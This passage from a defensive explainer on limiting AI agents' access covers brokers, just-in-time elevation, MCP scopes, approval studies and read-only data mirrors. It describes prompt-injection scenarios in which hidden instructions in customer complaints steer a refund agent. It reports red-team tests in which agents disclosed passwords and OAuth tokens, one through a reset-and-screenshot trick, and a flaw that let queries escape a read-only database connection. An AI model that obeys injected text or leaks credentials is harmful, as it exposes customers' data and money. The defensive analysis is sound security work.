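The ratings are the paper's own reading of the specifications. It rates MCP's authorization twice, and the two ratings differ on three of the eight requirements (replacing keys, revoking access and keeping a complete log). The general finding is better supported, because the standards were plainly written for different purposes.

To show that the parts can work together, they built a broker, a program that checks every tool call, in about 160 lines of Python. When one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that is narrower than the last and tied to the receiving agent. The broker blocked all four attacks and 11 more aimed at its own design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop. A broker on a separate machine would be slower, but the delay would still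 be small compared with the time a model takes to respond.

This is good evidence that the design is feasible, but weaker evidence that it would work in practice. The test didn't use a live model, and nobody else can repeat it because the code isn't public. The zero for forged tokens mostly confirms that HMAC works. Like the narrow tokens in Hagverdiyev's experiment, the broker allows any misuse that falls within the agent's grant.

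### When the person is a poor limit

Delegated identity works best when one identifiable person requests each task and already has roughly the access it requires. Joan's morning complaints fit this well, but other arrangements don't.

An agent in a team's chat channel serves several people with unequal rights. Suppose Joan shares a channel with Tom, who looks after a different 5,000 customers, and with the support manager, who can see all 200,000. If the agent has everyone's combined rights, Joan gains the manager's access. If it has only the rights that all three share, it can't open any order, because Joan's customers and Tom's don't overlap. It is better for the agent to use the rights of whoever asked. But if the manager asks about one of Tom's customers and the agent answers in the channel, Joan can read the answer. The shop would have to send such answers privately or check that everyone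 in the channel may see them. It would also have to keep the agent's memory of each person's tasks separate. No token can prevent a leak from that memory, because the agent can repeat what it has already read without calling the order service again.

A scheduled job may outlast the person who set it up. Suppose Joan has the agent refund late deliveries every night, then leaves the company. If the job needs fresh grants from the identity provider, it stops when its last token expires. That protects the data but also ends the refunds, perhaps without anyone noticing. If the job has a refresh token, it may carry on under Joan's name until someone revokes it. A permanent job should run under the agent's own identity, with a named employee responsible for it and a successor to take over when that employee leaves. P then drops out of the intersection, so A and G have to be narrow enough by themselves.

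A less obvious problem arises if Joan is promoted to support manager. Her rights grow from 5,000 customers to 200,000, and the reach of every agent that acts for her grows too, without anyone approving the agents' wider access. The shop can prevent this by writing her original customer group into the grant, so that G stays the same when P grows.

Some people already have too much access. When the support manager uses the agent, P covers all 200,000 customers, so the intersection is no smaller than with scopes alone. An agent can also make old permission mistakes more harmful. A manager who was mistakenly given access to a folder of salary records may never open it, but an agent that searches everything she can read may find it in seconds. The shop should correct her permissions and, until then, give the agent fewer rights than she has. If she needs to see every customer only a few times a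 month, neither she nor the agent needs that access the rest of the time.

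## Just-in-time elevation

Suppose the support manager checks for bad batches twice a month and needs access to every customer's orders for an hour each time. If the access were permanent, she and her agent would have it all month, about 730 hours, and use it for two. Just-in-time elevation would let the shop grant the access for only those two hours.

### Standing access and its alternatives

Just-in-time access, unlike standing access, starts when a person or program requests a permission for a task and ends automatically after a set time. It is the usual way to achieve zero standing privilege, which describes a whole system where nobody holds any powerful permission between tasks.

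| Arrangement | What the refund agent can do between tasks | What it can do during a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | Read and refund orders | Read and refund orders |
| Just-in-time access for refunds only | Read orders | Read and refund orders |
| Zero standing privilege | Request access | Read and refund orders |

Seelam and Ramani (2024), who announced Google Cloud's elevation service, describe it as a shift from "always-on standing privileges" to access on demand. The term "zero standing privileges" is a slight exaggeration, because the agent keeps the right to make requests and the system that grants them needs permanent authority to do so. An attacker who takes over that system can grant himself any access it can grant.

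### One elevation from request to record

Google Cloud rents out computing services, and its Privileged Access Manager temporarily gives an account extra roles, which are bundles of permissions. An administrator first creates an entitlement. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, this sets who may request the roles, whether they must give a reason, how long a grant can last and whether someone has to approve it. HashiCorp's Vault issues secrets to programs, including usernames and passwords for temporary database accounts. An elevation in either system goes through six steps:

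1. The agent's program requests access. In Google's system it asks for a fixed duration and, if the entitlement requires one, gives a reason.
2. A rule or a person decides. Google's system can grant a request automatically or hold it for approval. On the more expensive security tiers, Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* allows two levels of approval in sequence, with up to five approvals at each.
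3. The system issues the access. Google adds the roles to the requester's existing account. Vault creates new credentials and attaches a lease, which determines how long they last (HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management*).
4. The agent does its work.
5. The access expires. Google's system removes the roles when the grant ends, and Vault's credentials stop working when the lease does.
6. A record remains. Google's audit logs show who had access to what and when, and every Vault lease has an identifier that an operator can use to trace or revoke it.

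Because Google adds the roles to an existing account, every program running under that account gains them. If the shop runs ten copies of the refund agent under one identity, elevating one to handle a complaint elevates all ten. A temporary database account avoids this, and its unique username lets the shop match each query in the database's log to one task.

A role granted for a short time can still be broad. In Google's system, a role granted for an organisation also applies to every folder and project inside it. Access may also last longer than the default duration. The example account in HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management* is read-only and lasts one hour by default and 24 hours at most. According to HashiCorp's *manage dynamic leases*, a program can renew a lease until it reaches the maximum, so an agent allowed to renew its own lease could keep this account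 for a day. For the bad-batch check, the shop should set both the default and the maximum to one hour.

Software can also request elevation. Encore's platform, which deploys software to customers' cloud accounts, requests a Google grant for each deployment. According to Encore's *Just-in-time Access*, the platform requests access for the estimated time needed, waits until the grant is active, makes the change and lets the grant expire. The platform is conventional software whose actions are known in advance, so the role and duration are easy to choose.

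### What a time limit does and doesn't limit

A time limit reduces the hours an agent has access by less when the agent is busier. On a quiet day, the refund agent makes twelve refunds. If it holds orders.read and refunds.create for five minutes each time, it has access for one hour of the day instead of 24. On an average day it handles about 55 complaints, and it would have access for roughly four and a half hours.

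Shortening the time that access lasts helps most against theft and accidents between tasks. If a thief finds the agent's token in an old log, it will probably have expired. If Crane's token at PocketOS had existed only while he was changing a web domain, the agent would probably have found nothing it could use. But when an instruction is hidden in a complaint, the agent requests access to deal with that same complaint. The attack therefore happens while the agent has access, and removing access for the other 23 hours doesn't help.

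Programs are also fast. Suppose the order service answers 20 reads a second, and the agent is acting for Joan, whose rights limit it to 5,000 customers. If N is the number of customers in reach, r the number of reads per second and t the length of the elevation in seconds, the agent can read

min(N, r × t)

customers' records. It gets through all 5,000 in 250 seconds, with 50 seconds to spare. If it can issue refunds at the same speed, it can also pay out £250,000 in that time. To hold it to ten customers by time alone, the shop would have to end each elevation after half a second.

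It is better to limit the count directly. The order service could allow one refund and ten customers' records per elevation, which leaves room to look up the relative who bought the lamp. Twelve elevations would then expose at most 120 customers. The service should count records as well as calls, since one call may return a page of a hundred orders. It also needs a daily limit, because the agent can ask for another elevation when it reaches the first limit. Google's system allows a user at most ten open grants per entitlement, according to Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, but this doesn't limit how many grants the user can have over a day.

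Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget that covers all of an agent's elevations. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, and every minute it holds anything more uses up some of the budget, which refills over time. More powerful permissions use it faster, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Repeated requests raise the rate, and an agent that runs out returns to its baseline. The agent can see these rates when it plans, so it may choose a route that uses less of the budget or give up access it no longer needs. The idea of pricing access predates AI agents. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed a token for the risk of letting one person with a security clearance read one document for a day.

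Ending a lease doesn't remove what the agent has read from the model's context, so Parkinson and colleagues count everything an agent has held since its session began. They forbid any session to combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send things. The refund agent's ordinary job combines all three, so the session that reads the complaint and the order couldn't also issue the refund. The shop would have to hand that step to a separate program. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, and it isn't known whether language models would respond sensibly to the prices.

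### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can give away a credential that is still valid, and many agents hold credentials that last for months. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by the identity provider Okta of what agents do with the secrets they hold. The team tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, use the web and run commands on its user's computer, with several language models.

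| Model | Situation | What the agent disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safeguards | It had to fill in a form on a mock pie shop's website | Its whole store of passwords, keys and tokens, pasted into the email field |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An attacker told it to act as an IT helpdesk administrator | A Wi-Fi password, sent over the chat service Telegram |
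| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | An attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account | An OAuth token, in a screenshot |

In the last test, the attacker asked the agent to retrieve the token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed the token in a window on the computer instead. The attacker then reset the agent, so it no longer knew what the window contained, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted the screenshot in the chat. In another test, an agent sent the refresh token for a Gmail account over Telegram and immediately warned the user to revoke it.

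Kirk and Daly don't report how many attempts failed, so the tests show only that such disclosures can happen. Agents running on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and refused them. Kirk told IT Brew, in *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, that an attacker has to work "long and slow". The results from the small model are also weak evidence about the models most companies use. But an agent can't disclose a secret it never had, whichever model it runs on.

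A credential broker applies that principle by keeping the secrets outside the agent's reach. In its stronger form, it also makes calls on the agent's behalf. The refund agent would ask the broker to refund £40 on order 8841. The broker would check this against the current grant, attach the token, call the order service and return only the result. MiniScope handles a user's real credentials in much the same way. In the weaker form, the broker gives the agent a short-lived token to use directly. The agent could still disclose the token, but it would soon expire.

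The broker must run somewhere that the agent can't inspect. When OAuth isn't available, OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can read, and moving those secrets to another file on the same computer would achieve little. Someone who controls the agent can still make calls through the broker. The attacker on Telegram couldn't have stolen the token, but he could have told the agent to do anything the broker permitted until the user cut him off. The shop also has to protect the broker especially well, because it may hold the credentials of every agent the shop runs.

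### Further scopes in MCP

An agent that connects through MCP doesn't have to request all its scopes at the start. If it later tries something its token doesn't cover, the protocol's step-up authorization flow lets it ask for more:

1. The server refuses the call and names the scopes that the operation requires.
2. The client adds these to the scopes it has requested before.
3. It asks the authorization server for a new token with the combined set.
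4. It retries the call, giving up after a few failures.

This resembles just-in-time access, but the July 2026 specification doesn't make the added scopes expire. The access token expires, but a client with a refresh token can get another with the same scopes. When the client needs a new scope, it also requests all the old ones again. Suppose the refund agent starts with orders.read, adds refunds.create on Monday and needs vouchers.create on Thursday. Its client then asks for all three. After a few months, the agent may hold every scope it has ever needed.

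According to the Model Context Protocol project, the combined request keeps the client from losing permissions it needs for other operations. However, the shop itself has to make the extra scopes expire. *Security Best Practices* lets an authorization server issue fewer scopes than the client requested, so the shop's server could put refunds.create only in tokens that last five minutes and leave it out of renewals. It also recommends that servers log which scopes each client requested and received. But to save the user from repeated prompts, it recommends that servers demand related scopes along with the necessary one, which makes each elevation broader than the operation requires.

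The flow also doesn't establish that the user is present. WorkOS's *MCP: Scope step-up is not authentication step-up* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the server accepts the request even if the user has since left the building. The server lacks evidence that the user is still there. Asking for more scopes would be the wrong remedy, because the agent already has enough permission.

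The IETF's RFC 9470 lets a service refuse a request because the user's sign-in is too old or too weak, and specify how recent or strong the next one must be. A shop might require a fresh sign-in for any purchase above a certain price. MCP hasn't adopted the standard, so an MCP server has no agreed way to request one.

WorkOS recommends that the server send the user to a separate web page for approval. The page should confirm that the right person has opened it, since an attacker could start a request and trick someone else into approving it. It should also show the exact operation and require a fresh sign-in, which proves that the user is present but not that they have read the page. The approval should work once, for that operation with those arguments.

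### When a token outlives its revocation

A manager who spots a suspicious refund will want to end the elevation at once, but the token may keep working until it expires, as with Joan's dismissal. Many access tokens contain their scopes, their expiry time and the authorization server's signature, so the order service can verify them without checking the authorization server's records.

If the manager revokes a five-minute token after one minute, the agent can keep using it for four more. At 20 reads a second, it could read 4,800 records in that time. The order service could instead check the token with the authorization server on every request. Revocation would then take effect almost at once, but the service would make 20 extra calls a second and would stop working whenever the authorization server was down. If the service caches each result for 30 seconds, the agent can read at most 600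 more records after revocation. For refunds, which are few and cost money, the shop should check the token every time.

A delay can also occur after the agent has finished. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved and then waits in a queue. If the agent's limits shrink during the wait, and the program that takes the order from the queue relies on the earlier approval, it carries out a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. Shajari numbers each version of the agent's authority and attaches the number to every approval. The program rejects the order if that number differs from the current one. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the problem isn't limited to trading. If the shop sends refunds to its bank each night, it should check them again before sending them.

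### Who should approve

A person can approve each request, a rule can decide, or a language model can review requests and refer the doubtful ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared versions of these approaches in a study of 113 people who don't work in software. Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

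| | Approval of every call | Automatic review | User-written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Who decided | The participant | A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | Four rules, each set to "allow", "ask" or "never" |
| Questions per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjustment, the policies blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than approval of every call, and 14.5 points fewer than automatic review. The gap with automatic review was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The policies also didn't reliably save time when the time to write the rules was included.

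The rules blocked little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them to decide during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the policies, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action that touched private data went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked all of them without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

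The study can't show why people with policies approved more. Some probably wanted the actions. In each group, 84% to 100% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overreach but many travellers would welcome. The simulation also had no real consequences, and Yan recruited more people for the policy group partway through, although the original random sample gave a similar result.

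The automatic reviewer sorted the actions well, asking about all seven unrequested actions and only three of the required ones. But participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions it flagged, which suggests that better detection won't help much if the person asked tends to say yes. The results are weak evidence of how the reviewer would handle an attack, because nobody was trying to mislead it and it made only one fixed decision for each of 18 actions.

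Better choices on the consent page might help. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, in *Options, Not Clicks*. When an agent tries to search for pricing data, most software offers "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" also covers a later search through the user's private files. ConLeash lets the user allow searches only in the current file or only in the sales folder. For an email, it can limit both the attachments and the recipient. It then allows requests within the chosen limits without asking, and asks the user again about any others.

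On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a study with 16 people, participants chose a limited "always allow" 3.5 times as often as they chose an unlimited one in the ordinary interface, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The study shows that people like and use narrower options, but not that they make better decisions. A limited "always allow" is still standing access. The shop could limit both scope and time by offering the manager access to this order, or to this customer's orders, for five minutes.

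For routine elevations, a rule is probably the best approver, because the shop can write it once with care and fatigue won't affect it. For unusual ones, the approver should be someone who is responsible for the data or money and gains nothing from approving quickly. Joan wants to close her complaints, so she is a poor judge of whether her agent should get more access to do so.

### Evidence the agent can't write

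A misled agent will also write a misleading request. Suppose a hidden line in the lamp message claims that the customer also owns order 9002, that it cost £400, and that a manager has promised a refund today. The agent may repeat all this in its request for elevation, so the manager reads the attacker's claims in the agent's words. Recording the agent's reason is useful for later investigation, but it doesn't show that the reason is true.

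The approver therefore needs facts from sources that neither the agent nor the person who wrote the message can change.

| Claim in the request | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| This customer owns the order | The account that the customer signed in to when she complained |
| The order cost £400 and nobody has refunded it | The order service's own record |
| The parcel arrived damaged | The delivery company's report, if there is one |
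| A manager promised the refund | A note that the manager entered under her own name |
| It is urgent | None, so the approver should ignore it |

The approval page should fetch these records itself and show them beside the exact operation, with the agent's explanation clearly labelled as the agent's. It should also show how many elevations the agent has already had that day, since each request may look normal even if the series is unusual. The shop could also use these records in a rule that approves a refund automatically if the signed-in customer owns the order, it was delivered within the past 30 days, nobody has already refunded the order and the amount is no more than £100.

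Some claims can't be checked. A customer can send a photograph of someone else's broken lamp, and the delivery company may know nothing about the damage. The manager then has to decide how much the shop is willing to lose, as she would if an employee had asked.

### Tasks that suit elevation

Elevation works best for actions that are rare and consequential and that someone can describe precisely beforehand. Closing a customer's account, for example, may happen a few times a month and is hard to undo, and the request can name the account. Deploying new software and changing an employee's access also fit. In each case, a minute's delay for approval matters little compared with a mistake, and the permission would otherwise sit unused nearly all the time. The manager's search for bad batches fits as well, but it needs a high limit on records, so most of the protection has to come from the short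 duration and her approval.

Ordinary refunds are too frequent for a person to approve. At one minute each, 20,000 requests a year would take the manager 333 hours. A rule can approve them with almost no effort, but the shop has to build it, and refunds stop whenever the system that grants access fails.

Elevation, like single-transaction permission, is poorly suited to open-ended research. The agent that investigates returned lamps would have to request access for the whole working day to avoid constant interruptions, and a grant that long would give it nearly the same access as before.

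## Read-only curated mirrors

The agent that investigates returned lamps needs to read widely, but not to change records or see card numbers. A curated mirror suits it better than repeated requests for access. The mirror runs on a separate server, so the agent's searches don't slow the checkout, and it accepts no writes from the agent. The shop chooses what to copy and can mask some values, for instance by replacing names with codes. Several more familiar arrangements have only some of these properties.

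### Replicas, views and branches

A plain replica copies the whole database and stays up to date. Companies usually run one so they can switch to it if the main server fails. A view is a stored query that looks like a table, such as a list of orders without the prices, and reads the live data each time someone opens it. A writable branch starts as a copy of the database at one moment, and its user can change it without affecting the original.

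| Arrangement | What the agent can read | How current it is | Can the agent write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replica | Every table | Slightly behind production | No |
| View on the live database | The rows and columns in the view | Live | Only if its account has permission |
| Curated mirror | The rows and columns the shop copies | As of the last refresh | No |
| Writable branch | Everything in the database it came from | Fixed when someone creates it | Yes, on the branch |

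PostgreSQL, an open-source database, calls a replica that answers queries a hot standby. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*, every connection to it is strictly read-only, and users can't even create temporary tables. However, some functions on the standby can write to other databases, and if the main server fails and the standby takes over, open sessions stay connected and can start writing. Rietta's *Protect Production SQL Databases from AI/LLM Agentic SQL Query Risks* (2026), a post by a software consultancy, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it calls read replicas "the only 100% guarantee against data destruction". The shop should keep the agent off its emergency replica and give the agent an account without write permission wherever it connects.

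A plain replica also does nothing to keep data private. With one, the refund agent could read all 60 tables, including payroll. Rietta leaves the question of what an agent may read to a future article.

A view can hide the payroll table while still showing current data. But the agent needs an account on the production database to use it, and a heavy search through the view still competes with customer payments for the database's resources. If someone later gives that account a permission it shouldn't have, the agent gets live access to the data that permission covers. A view works best for short lookups that need current data.

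### How changes reach the mirror

The simplest mirror is a snapshot that the shop replaces every night. Continuous replication keeps the copy closer to production. PostgreSQL's *Architecture* describes how to replicate selected tables this way. The copy starts from a snapshot, and the main server then sends each change as it happens. The copy applies the changes in the order production committed them.

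PostgreSQL lets an operator choose which rows to copy with a filter on each table (PostgreSQL's *Row Filters* gives the rules) and which columns to copy with a list, but neither quite fits the shop's needs. A column list can contain only plain column names, so it can leave out an email address but can't replace it with a code. A row filter can't use functions whose results vary, according to Crunchy Data's *Row Filters*, so it can't refer to today's date. The shop could copy all orders since 7 October 2024, but to keep only the last 24 months it would need another program to delete old orders from the copy.

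PostgreSQL's *Column Lists* warns operators not to rely on column lists for security, because a malicious subscriber (the database that receives the copy) can obtain columns that the list leaves out. The subscriber also has to store a production credential, because it logs in to the main server to fetch changes. If the agent found that credential, it could bypass the mirror, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file.

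Having production push the data out is safer. An export program on the production side can read the changes, remove or mask what the agent shouldn't see, and write the rest to the mirror. Neither the agent nor the mirror then holds a credential for production, and the shop can block network connections from them to the production database. The export program needs wide access, but it runs fixed code and no model decides what it does.

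The export program should name each column it copies. If an operator sets no column list in PostgreSQL, it also copies any column added later. If the shop added dates of birth to its customers table, the agent would receive them without anyone deciding that it should.

### The refund agent's mirror

The shop copies 8 of its 60 tables and refreshes them every 15 minutes.

| Table | What the mirror holds |
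|---|---|
| Customers | A code for each customer and the year she joined, but no name, email address or phone number |
| Orders and order lines | The last 24 months, with the real order numbers |
| Products | Everything |
| Deliveries | Dates and status, with a code in place of the address |
| Payments | Order number, amount and date, but no card, bank or billing details |
| Refunds | Order number, amount and date |
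| Complaints | The text, without the email addresses and phone numbers that the export program recognises |

The export program computes the codes with HMAC, the function that macaroons use, and the secret key stays on the production side. The same address always produces the same code, so the agent can see that somebody else's order went to the address of the customer who complained, and can find the relative who bought the lamp as a gift. Without a secret key, anyone with a list of addresses could compute their codes and look for matches.

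The agent's footprint on the mirror is 8 operations, all reads, compared with 120 for the service account and 4 under the two scopes. The agent can again search the complaints table and find the forty other customers whose lamps arrived broken. If 120,000 of the 200,000 customers have ordered in the past 24 months, a hidden instruction could also make the agent read all their orders, though without names or card numbers. The shop could add rules to the mirror that limit Joan's agent to her 5,000 customers, but the agent that investigates returned lamps needs to see every customer's orders.

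Curation can also make an agent more accurate. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DAPLab, gives the example of a user who asks how many sales activities each account has. The activities are in two tables, but an agent might well count the entries in a third, called ActivityHistory, which is only a log of changes. If the operator leaves the log out of the mirror, the agent can't make this mistake.

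Notes about the data can also reduce the number of queries an agent makes. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each combined data from two databases. It averaged 12.7 queries per attempt without hints and 10.4 when the researchers added one, such as which column held the relevant information. The shop can put such notes in the mirror beside the tables.

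### A refund made ten minutes ago

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp also phones the shop, and one of Joan's colleagues refunds her at 14:02. The mirror last refreshed at 14:00, so when the agent reads the customer's written complaint at 14:12, it finds no refund and proposes one.

If the shop refreshes the mirror every R minutes and a colleague made the refund d minutes ago, the chance that the refund is missing is

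1 − d/R, when d is less than R,

and zero after that, assuming that each refresh is instantaneous. For a refund made ten minutes ago and a 15-minute refresh, the chance is one in three. If 200 customers a year both phone and write, and the colleague's refund comes at a random moment in the hour before the agent looks, the agent will miss about 25 refunds. At £50 each, paying them twice would cost £1,250 a year.

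A faster refresh would reduce this number, but not to zero. Even a hot standby has a measurable delay, and PostgreSQL's documentation describes a standby's data as "eventually consistent" with the main server. The agent can therefore propose a refund based on the mirror, but the order service has to check the live records for an earlier refund before it pays.

The check stops a double payment but not every mistake that old data can cause. The agent might tell a customer that her parcel is still in the warehouse when a van picked it up five minutes ago. Each result from the mirror should include the time of the last refresh, so that the agent can pass it on. A refresh that fails unnoticed is worse, because the mirror keeps returning data that gets older by the hour. The shop can set the mirror to reject queries once its data is more than, say, 30 minutes old.

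### Where to enforce read-only access

An operator can block writes in the tool that passes queries to the database, in the connection settings, or in the database account's permissions.

*AgentNLQ* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries, enforces read-only access in the tool. It refuses queries that contain any of nine kinds of statement, including insert, update, delete and drop. Such a list has to cover everything that can change a database. This one omits GRANT, for example, which changes who has access and is forbidden in a read-only transaction, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything not explicitly allowed applies here too. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed a flaw of this type in an MCP server for PostgreSQL databases, whose list of forbidden inputs was incomplete. An attacker who planted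 text in material submitted to the server might have been able to change data through a connection that was supposed to be read-only.

*SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a similar system that makes the connection itself read-only and calls this "a hard boundary". This is better than a list of forbidden words because the database itself rejects writes. But a session can often undo its own settings. postgresqlco.nf's PostgreSQL configuration guide, *default_transaction_read_only*, says a comparable setting helps prevent accidents but is "not really a security setting", because anyone can switch it off for their own session.

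Anthropic's reference server for connecting agents to PostgreSQL through MCP had a similar problem. It ran every query in a read-only transaction, but Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that a specially written query could escape the restriction and run any command the account allowed. The flaw was in the first release, in November 2024. Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the project in May 2025, but the published package stayed unpatched, and developers were still downloading it 21,000 times a week in August.

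In both cases the researchers recommend a database account that has only the permissions it needs. AWS calls this the strongest control because the database enforces the limit on every query. For read-only use, it advises operators to grant the account permission only to connect and to read the necessary parts of the database. It also advises them never to use an administrator's account, which would bypass row-level security. Datadog Security Labs point out that when several users share a connection, an attacker without write permission could still change its settings and make the next user's queries fail. The server should therefore open a new connection for each call.

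The shop's mirror needs such an account because a copy of selected tables is an ordinary database that accepts writes, unlike a hot standby. If the account's permissions fail, the agent can damage only the copy, which the shop can rebuild from production. Until someone notices the damage, though, the agent may propose refunds based on false records.

### What an agent can disclose by reading

Read-only access provides what Ang and colleagues call state safety, which keeps records from being corrupted, but not data safety, which keeps information from going where it shouldn't.

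The shop's mirror copies any instructions hidden in the complaints, and these may still lead an agent that can also write to customers to disclose other people's orders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design in which the model writes a program to process the data but never sees the data, so no stored text can influence the model. However, the model also can't tell whether the results answer the question. The shop could use this design to count broken lamps by product, but not for the refund agent, which has to read the complaint.

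Operators can't assume that a tool will withhold rows an agent shouldn't see. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) audited the documentation of 4,626 tools that retrieve information for agents. The documentation for 56.2% of the tools described no way to restrict access by document, row, field or user, and the share was 65.3% among MCP servers. Some of these tools may have undocumented controls, so the true share without them could be lower. A curated mirror works even with a tool that has no such controls, because the mirror doesn't contain the data the agent shouldn't see.

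Restricting the agent to totals doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. A rule that allows only totals would permit both queries, but subtracting the second answer from the first gives that employee's expenses. The agent could work out a customer's refunds from the shop in the same way, by asking for the total in one postcode with and without that customer.

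Ang and colleagues propose that databases enforce rules about how data may be combined and where it may go. In their tests on five database systems, such rules added almost no time to a standard set of queries. But a rule that looks at one query at a time would accept both totals, and tracking information across several queries, files and prompts is still a research problem. Asking a language model to judge the queries would be a poor substitute. When Ang and colleagues gave frontier models an example of the results and asked whether 13 queries broke a simple rule, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.4. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

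### Masked records and k-anonymity

A table without names can still identify people. Suppose the shop makes a second mirror for an agent that studies what different age groups buy. The export program removes the names but keeps each customer's postcode and year of birth. Here are six of the rows, lettered for reference, with a coarser version beside them.

| Customer | Postcode and year of birth | Coarser version | Bought |
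|---|---|---|---|
| A | LS6 2, 1984 | LS6, 1980s | Lamp |
| B | LS6 3, 1987 | LS6, 1980s | Pregnancy test |
| C | LS6 4, 1981 | LS6, 1980s | Kettle |
| D | LS8 1, 1952 | LS8, 1950s | Hearing-aid batteries |
| E | LS8 2, 1958 | LS8, 1950s | Hearing-aid batteries |
| F | LS8 5, 1955 | LS8, 1950s | Hearing-aid batteries |

Someone who knows that his neighbour shops there, lives in LS6 3 and was born in 1987 can find her row and learn that she bought a pregnancy test. Postcode sector and birth year are quasi-identifiers, fields that identify a person only in combination.

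k-anonymity measures the protection against this kind of linking. For each combination q of quasi-identifiers in the table, let n(q) be the number of people who share it. Then

k = the smallest n(q) in the table.

In the detailed version, every combination belongs to one person, so k = 1. In the coarser version, each combination belongs to three people, so k = 3. The row the neighbour is looking for could be any of the first three, so if he knows nothing else, he has a one in three chance of picking the right one.

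The other three customers all bought hearing-aid batteries, so anyone who knows that D lives in LS8 and was born in the 1950s learns what she bought without finding her row. k-anonymity limits how well someone can match a person to a row, but it doesn't restrict what the rows in a group have in common.

The result also depends on which fields the shop treats as quasi-identifiers. If the mirror included delivery dates and the neighbour had seen the parcel arrive, B's row might be unique again. Orders that share a customer code are even harder to protect. The shop would have to treat each customer's whole purchase history as one combination, and nearly every history would be unique because few people have bought the same five things in the same months.

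A higher k makes the data less useful. If the mirror grouped 120,000 customers by 100 districts and 8 decades of birth, the average group would have 150 people. But if only one customer in a rural district was born in the 1920s, k would fall to 1, and the shop would have to drop her row or merge her group with another to raise it. Each merger hides some of the differences that the agent is supposed to study.

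The refund agent's mirror can't be k-anonymous, because the agent has to find one particular order. Masking keeps names and addresses out of the agent's context, which makes a leak less harmful. But anyone who recognises an order can still link it to the customer and use her code to find everything else she bought in two years. Complaints can also identify customers, who often sign them.

### A second place to protect

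A thief who can't get into production may find the mirror easier to break into, because it has its own administrators, passwords and backups, and people tend to take less care of a copy than of the original. The shop should secure the mirror as it would any database of customers' orders, however much of the data it has masked.

Deletion also takes more work. If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, it has to remove her from production, the mirror, the mirror's backups and any files that agents have exported. A refresh removes her from the mirror only if the shop has set it up to copy deletions. PostgreSQL, for instance, lets an operator copy new rows only, and a mirror with that setting would keep every customer the shop had ever erased. Nobody updates snapshots, so the shop should delete each one on a fixed date.

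### Meta's previews and budgets

A company with thousands of analysts can't decide in advance what each of them needs, as the shop can for its refund agent. In August 2025, Meta described agents that help its employees get access to its data warehouse, a large store of data for analysis. When an employee runs into a restricted table, one agent suggests alternatives, such as a less restricted table, a query rewritten to avoid the restricted columns, or an analysis someone has already prepared. Another agent drafts a request for permission, which still involves a person. The data owner's agent handles incoming requests according to the owner's written procedures.

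For employees who are only exploring, the system can show part of a table. The steps are roughly these:

1. The employee's agent looks at her recent tasks, posts and documents to infer why she wants the data.
2. The owner's agent examines the query, including whether it asks for totals or a random sample, and reads the descriptions and rules attached to the tables.
3. A language model decides whether to allow the preview and gives its reasons.
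4. A separate risk calculation, based on fixed rules, checks the decision.

Each employee also has a daily data budget based on her typical use. Meta calls this budget its first line of defence. The fixed rules in step 4 guard against malfunctions in the model and attacks on it. They are a sensible precaution because the model bases its decision partly on posts and documents that other people may have written.

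The budget is probably the easiest part for a smaller company to copy, but it would need changing for agents. Meta sets it for each employee, so an agent working for an analyst who normally reads millions of rows would inherit her large budget. The shop could set a lower one for the agent. A cap on each query, such as the 50 rows that *SQL Query Engine* returns by default, doesn't replace a daily limit.

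Meta tests the system daily against past requests but doesn't publish its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often it allows too much. Past requests are also an imperfect standard, since some approvers may have been too generous.

### Trying changes on a branch

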